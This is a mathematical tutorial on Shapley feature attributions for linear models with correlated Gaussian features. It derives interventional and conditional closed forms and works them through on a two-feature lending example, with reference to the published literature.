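# Shapley attributions for linear models with correlated Gaussian features: closed forms and worked examples

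## The linear model, the Gaussian features and the two ways of removing a feature

A Shapley attribution splits one prediction of a statistical model among the model's input variables, called features. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a score of 53, while the average applicant scores 50. The attribution divides the 3-point difference among features such as the applicant's income and savings. Lloyd Shapley proposed the dividing rule in 1953 in cooperative game theory, as a way to share a joint payoff among players. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) describes it as a default tool for explaining predictions after the fact.

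Machine learning has two main versions of the Shapley rule, which agree when the features are independent and can disagree when they are correlated. For most models, the attributions are estimated by sampling or approximation, so it is hard to tell whether two explanations differ because they use different versions or because of estimation error. For a linear model with jointly Gaussian features, both versions have exact formulas, so estimation error is not a possible cause. With two features, the formulas are short enough to work through by hand.

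### The model and its features

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results:

f(x) = b + β1x1 + β2x2 + … + βMxM

Here M is the number of features, b is the intercept, βi is the coefficient of feature i, and x is the list of values for one case (one applicant, one patient). Each feature has a population mean μi. The deviation zi = xi − μi measures how far the case lies from that mean, and in terms of deviations the model becomes

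f(x) = (b + β1μ1 + … + βMμM) + β1z1 + … + βMzM

The term in brackets is the mean output, because deviations average to zero over the population. An attribution has to divide the amount after the brackets among the features.

The covariance of two features is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when the two features tend to lie on the same side of their means. A feature's covariance with itself is its variance, and the square root of the variance is the standard deviation. Dividing a covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation ρ, which runs from −1 to 1. In what follows, both features usually have variance 1, so their covariance equals their correlation. The M-by-M covariance matrix Σ has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. For two features of variance 1, it has ones on the diagonal and ρ in the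 other two places.

Features are jointly Gaussian when every weighted sum of them follows a normal distribution. This is a stronger condition than each feature being normal on its own. The means and the covariance matrix Σ then determine the whole distribution, and uncorrelated features are independent, which is not true of all distributions.

### The Shapley value

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains the Shapley value through a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. The profit when a group S works is v(S), and game theorists call the group a coalition. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the company earns 10 if only Ann works, 4 if only Bo works, 20 if both work and nothing if neither does. If Ann arrives first, she adds 10 and Bo then adds another 10. If Bo arrives first, he adds 4 and Ann then adds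 16. Each person's Shapley value is their average contribution over the two orders, which is 13 for Ann and 7 for Bo.

The general definition does the same for M players. For each ordering R, let S_R be the players who join before i. Then

φi = (1/M!) × the sum, over all M! orderings R, of [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

Many orderings put the same coalition S ahead of player i, so one can group them. The members of S can arrive in |S|! different orders before i, and the remaining M − |S| − 1 players in (M − |S| − 1)! orders after. That gives the second form of the Shapley value:

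φi = the sum, over all coalitions S without i, of [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

With two players, both weights are ½, so φ1 = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})]. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) write out the three-player case, where the weights are 1/3 for joining an empty coalition, 1/6 for joining each of the two possible single players, and 1/3 for joining both. M players form 2^M coalitions, so there are 8 for three players and 1,024 for ten. Aas and colleagues put the limit of exact calculation for a general model at roughly ten players.

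Shapley values always sum to v(everyone) − v(∅). In any one ordering, a player's contribution is the value after that player joins minus the value just before, so the intermediate values cancel when the contributions are added. The sum is the same for every ordering, so averaging over orderings doesn't change it. For a prediction, the sum is f(x) minus the mean output.

*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) restates four conditions from Shapley's work. One is additivity, under the name of efficiency. The other three are that players who contribute equally must receive equal shares (symmetry), a player who adds nothing to any coalition must receive nothing (the dummy condition), and the shares in a sum of two games must be the sums of the shares in each game (additivity in the game theorists' sense). Only the Shapley value meets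 all four. This uniqueness result picks out one division for each function v but does not determine how v is chosen, so it does not prove that a prediction has only one correct Shapley explanation, as people sometimes assume.

### From a model to a value function

A model given only half its inputs has no output, since f(1, ?) is undefined, whereas a company with half its staff still makes some profit or loss. Machine learning models are therefore not coalitional games "by default", as the 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues puts it, and somebody has to supply a value function v(S), the expected model output when only the features in the coalition S are known. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider the choice of value function often the most consequential in the procedure.

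The two main versions of v agree when no feature is known, where v(∅) is the mean output, and when every feature is known, where v is f(x). For the coalitions in between, they differ in how they fill in the unknown features, a set written U below.

The interventional version draws the unknown features without regard to the known ones:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_U)], with X_U drawn from its distribution in the whole population

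To value the coalition {income} for an applicant, one keeps the applicant's income, replaces their savings with those of people picked at random from the population, and averages the model's outputs over these combinations. Some of the combinations may be rare or impossible in real life.

The conditional version draws the unknown features from their distribution given the known ones:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

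The conditional version averages the model's output over only the people who have the applicant's income, each with their own savings. Real data may contain almost no such people. Chen and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which few people in any dataset will share exactly. In practice, the conditional version therefore needs a model of how the features depend on each other.

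One can also remove a feature by replacing it with a fixed baseline value, or by drawing each unknown feature independently, which breaks the dependence among the unknown features too. Chen and colleagues found that the interventional and conditional versions are by far the most common in practice.

For a linear model the choice becomes very concrete, because the average output of a linear model equals its output at the average inputs. Either version therefore comes to

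v(S) = mean output + the sum of βizi over the known features + the sum of βj × (expected zj) over the unknown ones

The two versions differ only in the expected deviation zj they assign to each unknown feature. The interventional version sets it to 0, so each feature's attribution is its coefficient times its deviation. The conditional version sets it to E[zj | z_S], the mean deviation among cases that share the known values. Because the model is linear, the spread of the unknown features and their correlations given the known ones do not affect either attribution, though they would matter for a nonlinear model.

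If a case is at the mean of every feature, all its Shapley values are zero under both value functions, however correlated the features are. Sarpong and Commey write that the two functions agree only when the features are mutually independent and otherwise yield different Shapley values. This is a fair rule of thumb, but too strong for single attributions.

### The Gaussian conditional mean

What remains is to find E[zj | z_S]. For jointly Gaussian features there is a standard formula, which Aas and colleagues use:

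E[x_U | x_S] = μ_U + Σ_US Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

Σ_SS is the covariance matrix of the known features, and Σ_US contains the covariances between the unknown and known features. The formula starts from the ordinary means of the unknown features and shifts them in proportion to the known features' deviations from their own means. The inverse of Σ_SS prevents double counting when the known features are correlated with each other.

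With two features of unit variance the blocks are single numbers, Σ_US = ρ and Σ_SS = 1, and the formula shrinks to

E[z2 | z1] = ρz1

With ρ = 0.6 and z1 = 1, the expected z2 is 0.6. To check this without matrices, let e = z2 − ρz1. The covariance of e with z1 is ρ − ρ × 1 = 0. Because the features are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance makes e independent of z1. So e averages to zero whatever z1 is, and the mean of z2 given z1 is ρz1.

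The same calculation works in natural units. Suppose income and savings, both measured in thousands, have standard deviations of 10 and 20, again with ρ = 0.6. The covariance is 0.6 × 10 × 20 = 120 and the variance of income is 100, so each extra thousand of income raises expected savings by 120/100 = 1.2 thousand. Someone whose income is 10 thousand above average has expected savings 12 thousand above average, which is 0.6 of a standard deviation, as before.

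The formula also works in the other direction. Among people whose savings are one standard deviation above the mean, expected income is 0.6 standard deviations above its mean. The formula gives the expected value of one feature given the other, and it holds whether income causes savings, savings cause income or something else causes both.

### How the two versions arose

The split between the two ways of removing a feature goes back to the paper that made the method popular. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and defined SHAP values through the conditional expectation. Exact computation is difficult, so they assumed that features are independent and replaced the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones with their distribution in the whole population. That step turns the conditional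 version into the interventional one, so when features are correlated, the definition and the approximation describe different quantities.

(Anyone checking additivity against that paper will run into a small slip. Its corollary on linear models gives the base value, the part of the prediction that belongs to no feature, as the intercept b. This holds only if the means contribute nothing. Take f = 10 + 3x with a mean x of 4. At x = 5 the output is 25 and the deviation contributes 3, so the base value has to be the mean output, 22, and 10 would leave the sum at 13. Aas and colleagues print the correct form.)

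In 2019 two groups drew opposite conclusions from the mismatch. Aas and colleagues, at the Norwegian Computing Center, accepted the conditional definition and set out to correct the independence assumption. They proposed four ways of estimating the conditional distribution, the first of which assumes Gaussian features. In one of their simulations, with a linear model and three equally correlated Gaussian features, the original method did well under independence, but all the alternatives beat it once the correlation ρ exceeded 0.05. They judged every method against the true conditional attributions, so the experiment measures how poorly interventional attributions estimate conditional ones. It does not test whether users should want conditional attributions.

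Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that SHAP should remove features by averaging over their marginal distribution. SHAP had treated this as an approximation to averaging over their conditional distribution given the remaining features, a definition they considered mistaken. They reasoned that a model's inputs cause its output, and that finding the effect of a cause means setting it by hand while the other inputs keep their usual distribution. They distinguished an applicant's real income from the number entered into the program. Changing that number doesn't change the applicant's savings, so the argument needs no theory of how income and savings affect each other in the world. They listed the work of Aas and colleagues among the attempts to "improve" SHAP that they believed were flawed.

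A year later, Lundberg and Lee co-wrote *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), which argues that the choice between conditional and interventional Shapley values depends on the application. The paper compares the two using linear models, because there the whole problem reduces to the conditional mean. One of its test cases is f = x1 + 2x2 + 3x3, with every feature equal to 1 and every mean equal to 0. When the features are independent, both versions give attributions of 1, 2 and 3. Correlation redistributes the conditional attributions but doesn't change the interventional ones.

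Practice still varies. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used implementation for tree-based models, default to the interventional version, while the R package shapr, which grew out of the work of Aas and colleagues, offers a broad range of conditional estimators. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) nonetheless calls the conditional formulation standard. Two analysts using well-known software can therefore explain the same prediction with different quantities, both called Shapley values.

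Papers name the two ways of removing a feature inconsistently, so the formula for v(S) is a safer guide than the label. "Marginal" is another name for interventional, and "observational" for conditional. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses "plain SHAP" for the conditional version but notes that parts of the literature use the phrase for the interventional one. It also uses "interventional expectation" in connection with causal SHAP, which is a separate method. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) describes the interventional version as assuming independent features. That description fits if the aim is to approximate the conditional version. But if the interventional attribution is treated as a quantity in its own right, as Janzing and colleagues treat it, it assumes nothing about how the features depend on each other.

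### A running example

The lender's model from the opening serves as the example for the calculations to come. It has two features, income (feature 1) and savings (feature 2), both standardised: each is a deviation from the population mean divided by the standard deviation. The score is

f = 50 + 2z1 + 1z2, with ρ = 0.6

Standardised features have mean zero, so the intercept of 50 is also the mean output.

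| | z1 (income) | z2 (savings) | Output | Amount to divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1 | 1 | 53 | 3 |
| Case B | 1 | −1 | 51 | 1 |

The applicants have the same income, so the coalition {income} has the same value for both, and under the conditional version both have expected savings of 0.6. Among people with z1 = 1, the variance of z2 is 1 − ρ² = 0.64, so its standard deviation is 0.8. The applicant in case A has savings 0.4 above the expected value, or half a standard deviation. The applicant in case B has savings 1.6 below it, or two standard deviations, and only about 2 in 100 people with that income have savings so low.

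## Computing interventional attributions

In a linear model, the interventional attribution of a feature is its coefficient times its deviation:

φi = βi(xi − μi) = βizi

The proof is short, and following it shows why the formula needs fewer conditions than many papers attach to it.

### The derivation

Take any coalition S under the interventional version. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so each term of the model can be averaged separately. A known feature j contributes βjxj, and an unknown one contributes its coefficient times its population mean, βjμj:

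v(S) = b + the sum of βjxj over the known features + the sum of βjμj over the unknown ones

Now let feature i join the coalition. Only its own term changes, from βiμi to βixi, and everything else cancels in the subtraction:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = βixi − βiμi = βi(xi − μi)

The right-hand side does not depend on the coalition S, so feature i adds the same amount no matter when it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of this amount over all orderings, which is the amount itself. The coalition form of the Shapley value gives the same result because its weights sum to 1.

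For a model with ten features, the formula takes ten multiplications, while the general method requires 1,024 coalition values. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) points out that the attribution is the change in the output when one sets the feature to its average and leaves the others unchanged. A feature whose value equals its mean therefore has zero attribution, even if its coefficient is large. A feature with a zero coefficient always has zero interventional attribution, but its conditional attribution can be nonzero.

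### What the proof needs

The proof uses linearity and the feature means. It does not require independence, because the mean of a sum equals the sum of the means even when the variables are dependent. It does not require Gaussian features either, so the result also holds for a heavily skewed feature or a yes/no feature coded as 1 and 0, whose mean is the proportion of ones.

Papers often state the formula more narrowly than necessary. Aas and colleagues prove it for independent features, and Biccari and colleagues for independent Gaussian features. Both need independence because they start from the conditional value function. Aas and colleagues use it in only one step of their proof, to turn the conditional value function into the interventional one. A proof that starts from the interventional value function can skip that step, so it doesn't need independence. In *Model Monitoring in the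 Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) correctly gives the formula for linear models and requires independence only in the conditional case.

The argument does not require linearity. The same subtraction works for any generalized additive model, f(x) = b + g1(x1) + … + gM(xM), where each feature enters through its own curve. Feature i then receives gi(xi) minus the population average of gi. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove a broader form of this result in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*. It holds for interventional attributions however strongly the features depend on each other, but for conditional attributions it requires independence. They also fitted an additive model to a public dataset and ran Kernel SHAP, a widely used estimator of interventional attributions. For the feature they plotted, the estimates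 lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

The formula does not hold when features interact. If f = x1x2, then x1 adds (x1 − μ1)x2 when x2 is already known. When nothing is known, x1 adds x1μ2 minus the mean of x1x2. That mean includes the covariance of the two features, so with an interaction, correlation affects interventional attributions as well.

### The running example

In the lender's score, 50 + 2z1 + z2, unknown features take their mean deviation, 0.

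| Known features | v in case A (1, 1) | v in case B (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| Income | 52 | 52 |
| Savings | 51 | 49 |
| Both | 53 | 51 |

In case A, income adds 52 − 50 = 2 if it joins first and 53 − 51 = 2 if it joins second. Savings add 1 in either order. In case B, income again adds 2 in both orders, and savings add −1. The attributions are therefore (2, 1) in case A and (2, −1) in case B. They sum to 3 and 1 respectively, which are the amounts to divide. The calculation does not use the correlation of 0.6, so the attributions would be the same at ρ = 0 or ρ = −0.9.

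Changing the units doesn't change the attributions either. With standard deviations of 10 thousand for income and 20 thousand for savings, the coefficients become 0.2 and 0.05 points per thousand. The applicant in case A is 10 thousand above the mean in income and 20 thousand above it in savings, so the attributions are still 0.2 × 10 = 2 and 0.05 × 20 = 1. The ratio of the coefficients is now four to one while the ratio of the attributions is still two to one, which is a good reason not to judge importance by raw coefficients.

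### The choice of reference population

The attributions depend on the population used to compute the mean in the formula, so they are incomplete unless that population is named. Suppose the lender compares the applicant in case A only with approved applicants, whose income averages 0.5 and savings 1.2 on the same scale. Income now gets 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 and savings get 1 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.2. These sum to 0.8, the difference between the applicant's score of 53 and the approved applicants' mean score of 52.2. The attribution to savings was positive relative to the general population but is slightly negative here, although the model and the applicant are the same.

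The difference between two applicants' attributions for a feature does not depend on the reference population, because changing the feature's reference mean shifts both attributions by the same amount. The savings attributions in cases A and B therefore differ by 2 points whichever population is used.

Two features with equal coefficients and equal values can receive different attributions if their means differ, which can look unfair. Janzing and colleagues discuss an example that Sundararajan and Najmi had raised against this kind of attribution. The model is f = x1 + x2, and the features are independent, each equal to 1 or 2. x1 equals 2 with probability 0.9 and x2 with probability 0.2, so the means are 1.9 and 1.2. When both features equal 2, their attributions are 0.1 and 0.8, although the model treats them identically. Sundararajan and Najmi counted this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing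 and colleagues reply that the value farther from its mean does more to explain why the output is unusual. That seems right, since the attributions divide up the output's distance from its own mean.

### The choice of features

One can write the lender's score in more than one way:

2z1 + z2 = 3z1 + (z2 − z1)

The right-hand side uses income and a new feature, savings minus income (both in standard deviations). The model gives every applicant the same score as before, but the coefficient of income is now 3, and its attribution is also 3 in both cases.

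| Features | Score above 50 | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income; savings | 2z1 + z2 | 2; 1 | 2; −1 |
| Income; savings minus income | 3z1 + (z2 − z1) | 3; 0 | 3; −2 |
| Income; savings minus 0.6 × income | 2.6z1 + (z2 − 0.6z1) | 2.6; 0.4 | 2.6; −1.6 |

The attributions differ because "changing income alone" means something different in each row. In the first row, savings are held fixed. In the second, the difference is held fixed, so savings rise by one unit for each extra unit of income. Rescaling a single feature doesn't change the attributions, as the change of units showed, but mixing features together can. The interventional attribution is therefore exact for a given list of inputs, but the modeller partly chooses that list.

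The third row uses the leftover part of savings, which is independent of income when ρ = 0.6. The interventional and conditional versions agree on these two features. Chen and colleagues suggest that rewriting models in terms of underlying independent factors could remove the need to choose between the two versions. But independent factors are not unique. One could instead keep savings and use the leftover part of income, z1 − 0.6z2. The score minus 50 is then 2.2z2 + 2(z1 − 0.6z2), and case A splits into 2.2 for savings and 0.8 for the rest of income. Correlation is symmetric, so the data cannot determine which feature should come first.

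### Logistic regression

Lenders often use logistic regression to predict a probability p, such as the chance of repayment. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are linear in the features, so the coefficient-times-deviation formula holds for the log-odds but not for p.

If the log-odds of repayment are 2z1 + z2, the attributions in case A are 2 and 1 on that scale, as before. On the probability scale, the contribution of income depends on whether savings were added before it, so the cancellation in the proof no longer happens. An applicant at the mean of both features has a 50% chance of repaying, and raising income by one standard deviation lifts this to 88%, a gain of 38 percentage points. If savings are already one standard deviation above the mean, the same rise in income lifts the chance from 73% to 95%, a gain of only 22 points. The correlation can also affect the attributions, because it changes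 how widely the log-odds vary, and the mean probability in the population depends on that spread.

*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) derives separate Shapley values for the log-odds, the probability and the final yes/no decision of one model, even though its features are independent and the interventional and conditional versions therefore coincide. Aas and colleagues note that attributions of a probability, summed over some of the features, can easily fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Log-odds avoid this problem, but people find contributions to log-odds hard to interpret, and Aas and colleagues conclude that the choice is more practical than mathematical. Anyone reporting attributions should at least name the scale. For example, Chen and colleagues tested explanations of loan decisions by setting features to their means and tracking the log-odds of default. On that scale,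 setting a feature to its mean changes the output by exactly the feature's interventional attribution.

### Combinations that never occur

The standard objection to the interventional version is that it evaluates the model on "impossible data points", a complaint Chen and colleagues report from earlier work. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the example of someone under 16 with a driver's licence. Valuing the coalition {age} for a 15-year-old combines the age of 15 with licence statuses from the whole population, most of which belong to adults.

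Any combination of jointly Gaussian features is possible unless ρ is exactly 1 or −1, so the question in the lender's example is how rare the combinations are. With income fixed at 1, we can call savings unusual if they are more than two standard deviations from their mean, both calculated at that income. About 5 in 100 real applicants with that income have unusual savings. Drawing savings from the whole population instead raises this to about 17 in 100 at ρ = 0.6 and about 69 in 100 at ρ = 0.95.

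Unlikely combinations of income and savings do not cause problems in the calculation for a linear model. Its outputs for all the invented applicants average to its output at mean savings, so one could instead evaluate a single applicant with income 1 and savings 0. At ρ = 0.6 this applicant is ordinary, with savings three quarters of a conditional standard deviation below the mean for that income. A more flexible model's outputs far from the training data may be close to arbitrary, and the average includes them all.

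Whether the linear model is any good at such points is a separate matter. Take ρ = 0.95 and compare the lender's model with a rival, 50 + 3z1. Their scores differ by z2 − z1, which has a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points, while the scores themselves vary by about 3. For nearly all applicants the two models are hard to tell apart. In case B they give 51 and 53, with attributions of (2, −1) and (3, 0), and each set is correct for its own formula. Only applicants with high incomes and low savings could show which model is better, and the lender has almost none. (Fitted coefficients are also unstable in such data.)

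Rozenfeld, who favours the interventional version, replies that these difficulties come from sparse data or poor extrapolation, and are practical problems that can often be at least partly fixed. This is fair for rare combinations, since the lender could look for more such applicants. No data can be collected for the 15-year-old driver, but the model's prediction can't be wrong there either, because there is no true answer.

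*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* explores a compromise that replaces a feature with its mean given the features that have already joined, and averages the change in output over all orders. For income in case A, the replacement value is 0 if income joins first and 0.6 if it joins after savings. The output changes by 2 in the first order and 0.8 in the second, so income gets the average, 1.4. Savings get 0.7 by the same method. The invented applicants are more realistic, but the two attributions sum to 2.1 instead of 3. The method assigns the remaining 0.9 to a separate part that reflects the dependence between the features.

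Janzing and colleagues distinguish between a person and the program's inputs. This answers the objection for questions about the program, since anyone can type in an age of 15 and tick the box for a licence. It is less helpful to an applicant who wants to know what would happen if their own circumstances changed. In case A, an income attribution of 2 means that the program would return 51 for average income and the same savings. But if savings come out of income, and each standard deviation of lost income also lowers savings by 0.6 standard deviations, an actual drop to average income would reduce the applicant's score to 50.4.

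## Computing conditional attributions for two features

For two jointly Gaussian features with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the conditional attributions are

φ1 = β1z1 + (ρ/2)(β2z1 − β1z2)

φ2 = β2z2 + (ρ/2)(β1z2 − β2z1)

The first term in each line is the interventional attribution, and the second is the difference between the conditional and interventional attributions. The second terms are equal in size and opposite in sign, so they cancel when added, and the conditional attributions still sum to β1z1 + β2z2.

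### The derivation

Two features form four coalitions. Under the conditional version, an unknown feature's expected deviation is ρ times the known feature's deviation. With m for the mean output, the four values are

v(∅) = m

v({1}) = m + β1z1 + ρβ2z1

v({2}) = m + β2z2 + ρβ1z2

v({1,2}) = m + β1z1 + β2z2

The terms with ρ are the only difference from the interventional version. If feature 1 joins first, it adds

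v({1}) − v(∅) = β1z1 + ρβ2z1

This is its own term plus the part of feature 2's term that it predicts. If feature 1 joins second, it adds

v({1,2}) − v({2}) = β1z1 − ρβ1z2

This is feature 1's term minus the part already predicted from feature 2. The average of the two lines is φ1, and swapping the labels 1 and 2 gives φ2.

The supplement to *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* contains the same result for a gene variable G and a disease-state variable D with correlation γ. The paper computes v({G}) by integrating the model over the normal distribution of D given G, which takes longer than inserting the conditional mean but gives the same value, β1G + γβ2G. The formulas also matched the output of the authors' software.

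Rozenfeld states the formula slightly too generally, for any two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The derivation also requires the conditional mean of z2 given z1 to be ρz1, and that of z1 given z2 to be ρz2, which joint normality guarantees but correlation alone does not. For example, if z1 is normal and z2 is its sign (+1 or −1), their correlation is about 0.8. At z1 = 1, the formula would then use about 0.8 as the expected value of z2, although z2 is certain to be 1.

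### The running example

The lender's score is 50 + 2z1 + z2, with ρ = 0.6. When only income is known, each unit of z1 adds 2 points directly and 0.6 through expected savings. When only savings are known, each unit of z2 adds 1 point directly and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 through expected income.

| Known features | v in case A (1, 1) | v in case B (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| Income | 52.6 | 52.6 |
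| Savings | 52.2 | 47.8 |
| Both | 53 | 51 |

In case A, income adds 2.6 if it joins first and 53 − 52.2 = 0.8 if it joins second, which averages to 1.7. Savings add 2.2 if they join first and 0.4 if they join second, which averages to 1.3. The conditional attributions are therefore (1.7, 1.3), compared with (2, 1) for the interventional version.

In case B, income adds 2.6 if it joins first and 51 − 47.8 = 3.2 if it joins second, for an average of 2.9. Savings add −2.2 if they join first and −1.6 if they join second, for an average of −1.9. The attributions move from (2, −1) to (2.9, −1.9) and still sum to 1.

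Collecting the terms for each deviation gives a formula for any applicant:

φ1 = 2.3z1 − 0.6z2

φ2 = 1.6z2 − 0.3z1

Income has the same value in both cases, but its attribution is 1.7 in one and 2.9 in the other because it also depends on the other feature's value. Biccari and colleagues point out that this dependence on other features' values holds for any number of correlated features.

A feature at its mean can therefore have a positive or negative conditional attribution. Take an applicant with average income and savings one standard deviation above the mean, whose score is 51. The interventional attributions for income and savings are (0, 1), and the conditional ones are (−0.6, 1.6). People with such savings have an expected income of 0.6, which adds 1.2 points to their expected score. Adding income after savings removes those 1.2 points, because the applicant's income is only average,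 while adding it first changes nothing. Income's conditional attribution is the average of these two changes, −0.6.

Whether this is a strength depends on what a reader considers normal. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) use a model of bike rentals to compare two days with a temperature of 13 degrees, one in autumn and one in winter. Interventional attributions give the same explanation on both days, although 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for autumn. They consider this counterintuitive, because people tend to explain an event by comparing it with what is normal in the circumstances. The lender's conditional attributions reflect such a comparison, since savings of 1 receive 1.3 points when income is also 1, but 1.9 points when income is −1 and such savings are more surprising.

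### What the second term moves

Rozenfeld finds the first term of the formula intuitive and the second "difficult to interpret". It is easier to read as two separate transfers of credit:

- (ρ/2)β2z1 moves from feature 2 to feature 1. It is half of the points that feature 1 predicts feature 2 will contribute.
- (ρ/2)β1z2 moves from feature 1 to feature 2. It is half of the points that feature 2 predicts feature 1 will contribute.

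The halves appear because each transfer happens in only one of the two orders.

In case A, income of 1 predicts savings of 0.6, which contributes 0.6 points, and half of that, 0.3, moves from savings to income. Savings of 1 predict income of 0.6, which contributes 1.2 points, and half of that, 0.6, moves from income to savings. Income's attribution therefore falls by 0.3. In case B, the first transfer again adds 0.3 to income's attribution. Savings of −1 predict income of −0.6, which contributes −1.2 points, so −0.6 moves from income to savings. This raises income's attribution by another 0.6, for a total increase of 0.9.

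The transfers cancel when β2z1 = β1z2. For example, an applicant with income 2 and savings 1 has attributions of (4, 1) under both versions, even though the features are correlated.

*RelShap* (2026) contains an example in which credit moves in only one direction, from the second feature to the first. The model is linear in two features, and the first feature determines the second exactly. The method does not assume that the first can be inferred from the second, so when only the second is known, it draws the first from the whole population. Compared with the interventional version, the first feature gains half the product of the second feature's coefficient and its deviation from the mean, and the second feature loses the same amount. With correlated Gaussian features, each feature predicts the other, so credit moves in both directions and the formula gives only the net result.

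Heskes and colleagues divide each contribution differently, into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in expected output when the joining feature takes its actual value and the expectations for the unknown features stay fixed. The indirect effect is the further change from updating those expectations.

In case A, the direct effects average 1.4 for income and 0.7 for savings, the same as under the compromise method of *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*. That method leaves the remaining 0.9 undivided, while the conditional version divides it according to the indirect effects. The indirect effect of income is 0.6 if income is added first and 0 if it is added second, an average of 0.3. For savings, it is 1.2 if added first and 0 if added second, an average of 0.6.

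### Features with unequal variances

When the standard deviations σ1 and σ2 differ, the two predictions have different slopes. Each unit of z1 raises the expected z2 by ρσ2/σ1, and each unit of z2 raises the expected z1 by ρσ1/σ2. The rest of the derivation stays the same:

φ1 = β1z1 + (ρ/2)[β2(σ2/σ1)z1 − β1(σ1/σ2)z2]

φ2 = β2z2 + (ρ/2)[β1(σ1/σ2)z2 − β2(σ2/σ1)z1]

Biccari and colleagues prove a general formula for any positive-definite covariance matrix, and with two features it reduces to this one.

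In case A, income is 10 thousand above its mean and savings are 20 thousand above theirs, one standard deviation each. The coefficients are 0.2 and 0.05 points per thousand, so income contributes 2 points and savings 1 point before adjusting for correlation. Given the applicant's income, expected savings are 12 thousand above the mean, which is worth 0.6 points. Given the savings, expected income is 6 thousand above the mean, which is worth 1.2 points. Adding half of 0.6 to income's contribution and subtracting half of 1.2 gives 1.7, and the opposite adjustment to savings gives 1.3, so the attributions are again 1.7 and 1.3.

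An easy mistake is to put raw coefficients and deviations into the unit-variance formula. In case A, the second term becomes 0.3 × (0.05 × 10 − 0.2 × 20) = −1.05, and the attributions are 0.95 and 2.05. These still sum to 3 because the errors in the two attributions cancel, so checking the sum will not reveal the mistake. The shorter formula works if each deviation is first divided by its feature's standard deviation and each coefficient is multiplied by that same standard deviation.

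### Whether conditional attributions spread credit

People often describe conditional attributions as spreading credit among correlated features. In their 2020 comparison of the two versions, Chen and colleagues concluded from a simulation that "correlation splits the β as credit between correlated variables". The 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues explains that this happens because knowing one feature gives information about the features correlated with it. This accounts for the credit a feature receives when it joins first. When it joins second, its contribution is measured from a prediction that may have been too high or too low, which can widen the gap between the attributions.

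That simulation used the test case f = x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 with every deviation equal to 1. In one setting, only features 2 and 3 are correlated, so feature 1 keeps its attribution of 1 and the two-feature formula gives the other two 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. At ρ = 0.6 these are 2.3 and 2.7, so the correlation does bring the two attributions closer together. But if x3 is −1 instead of 1, it moves them further apart, from interventional values of 2 and −3 to conditional values of 3.5 and −4.5.

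The lender's two cases show the same contrast. When both deviations equal z, the difference between the attributions is

φ1 − φ2 = (1 − ρ)(β1 − β2)z

A positive correlation shrinks this difference, which falls from 1 to 0.4 in case A. When the deviations are z and −z, the difference is

φ1 − φ2 = (1 + ρ)(β1 + β2)z

When the deviations are equal and opposite, a positive correlation widens the gap between the two attributions, from 3 to 4.8 in case B. A negative correlation reverses both results, narrowing the gap when the deviations are equal and opposite and widening it when they are equal with the same sign.

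Conditional attributions can be further apart than interventional ones even when both features lie on the same side of their means. For an applicant with income 1 and savings 2, the interventional attributions are equal, (2, 2), but the conditional ones are (1.1, 2.9), because savings of 2 predict a higher income than the applicant has.

At ρ = 0.6, the two attributions are closer together under the conditional version than under the interventional version for only about 30% of the lender's applicants. The distance between them is |2z1 − z2| under the interventional version and |2.6z1 − 2.2z2| under the conditional version.

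The common statement describes averages better. Across applicants, the income attribution's standard deviation is 2.0 under both versions, while the savings attribution's rises from 1 to 1.44. The two features therefore look more alike to an analyst who ranks them by the average size of their attributions, as Chen and colleagues did with genes in the 2020 paper. The analyst can't tell much from these averages about which way the credit will move for a single applicant.

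### The average of two regressions

We can also compute the conditional attributions without using coalitions. We choose an order for the features and regress the later one on the earlier one, which means fitting the straight line that best predicts it. The earlier feature gets credit for its own term and for everything it predicts about the later one. The later feature gets credit only for the part of its value that the line fails to predict. We then repeat this in the other order and average each feature's credit over the two orders.

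If income comes first, it receives 2z1 + 0.6z1 = 2.6z1 and savings receive z2 − 0.6z1. If savings come first, they receive z2 + 1.2z2 = 2.2z2 and income receives 2(z1 − 0.6z2).

| | Income, case A | Savings, case A | Income, case B | Savings, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | 2.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 | −1.6 |
| Savings first | 0.8 | 2.2 | 3.2 | −2.2 |
| Average | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.9 | −1.9 |

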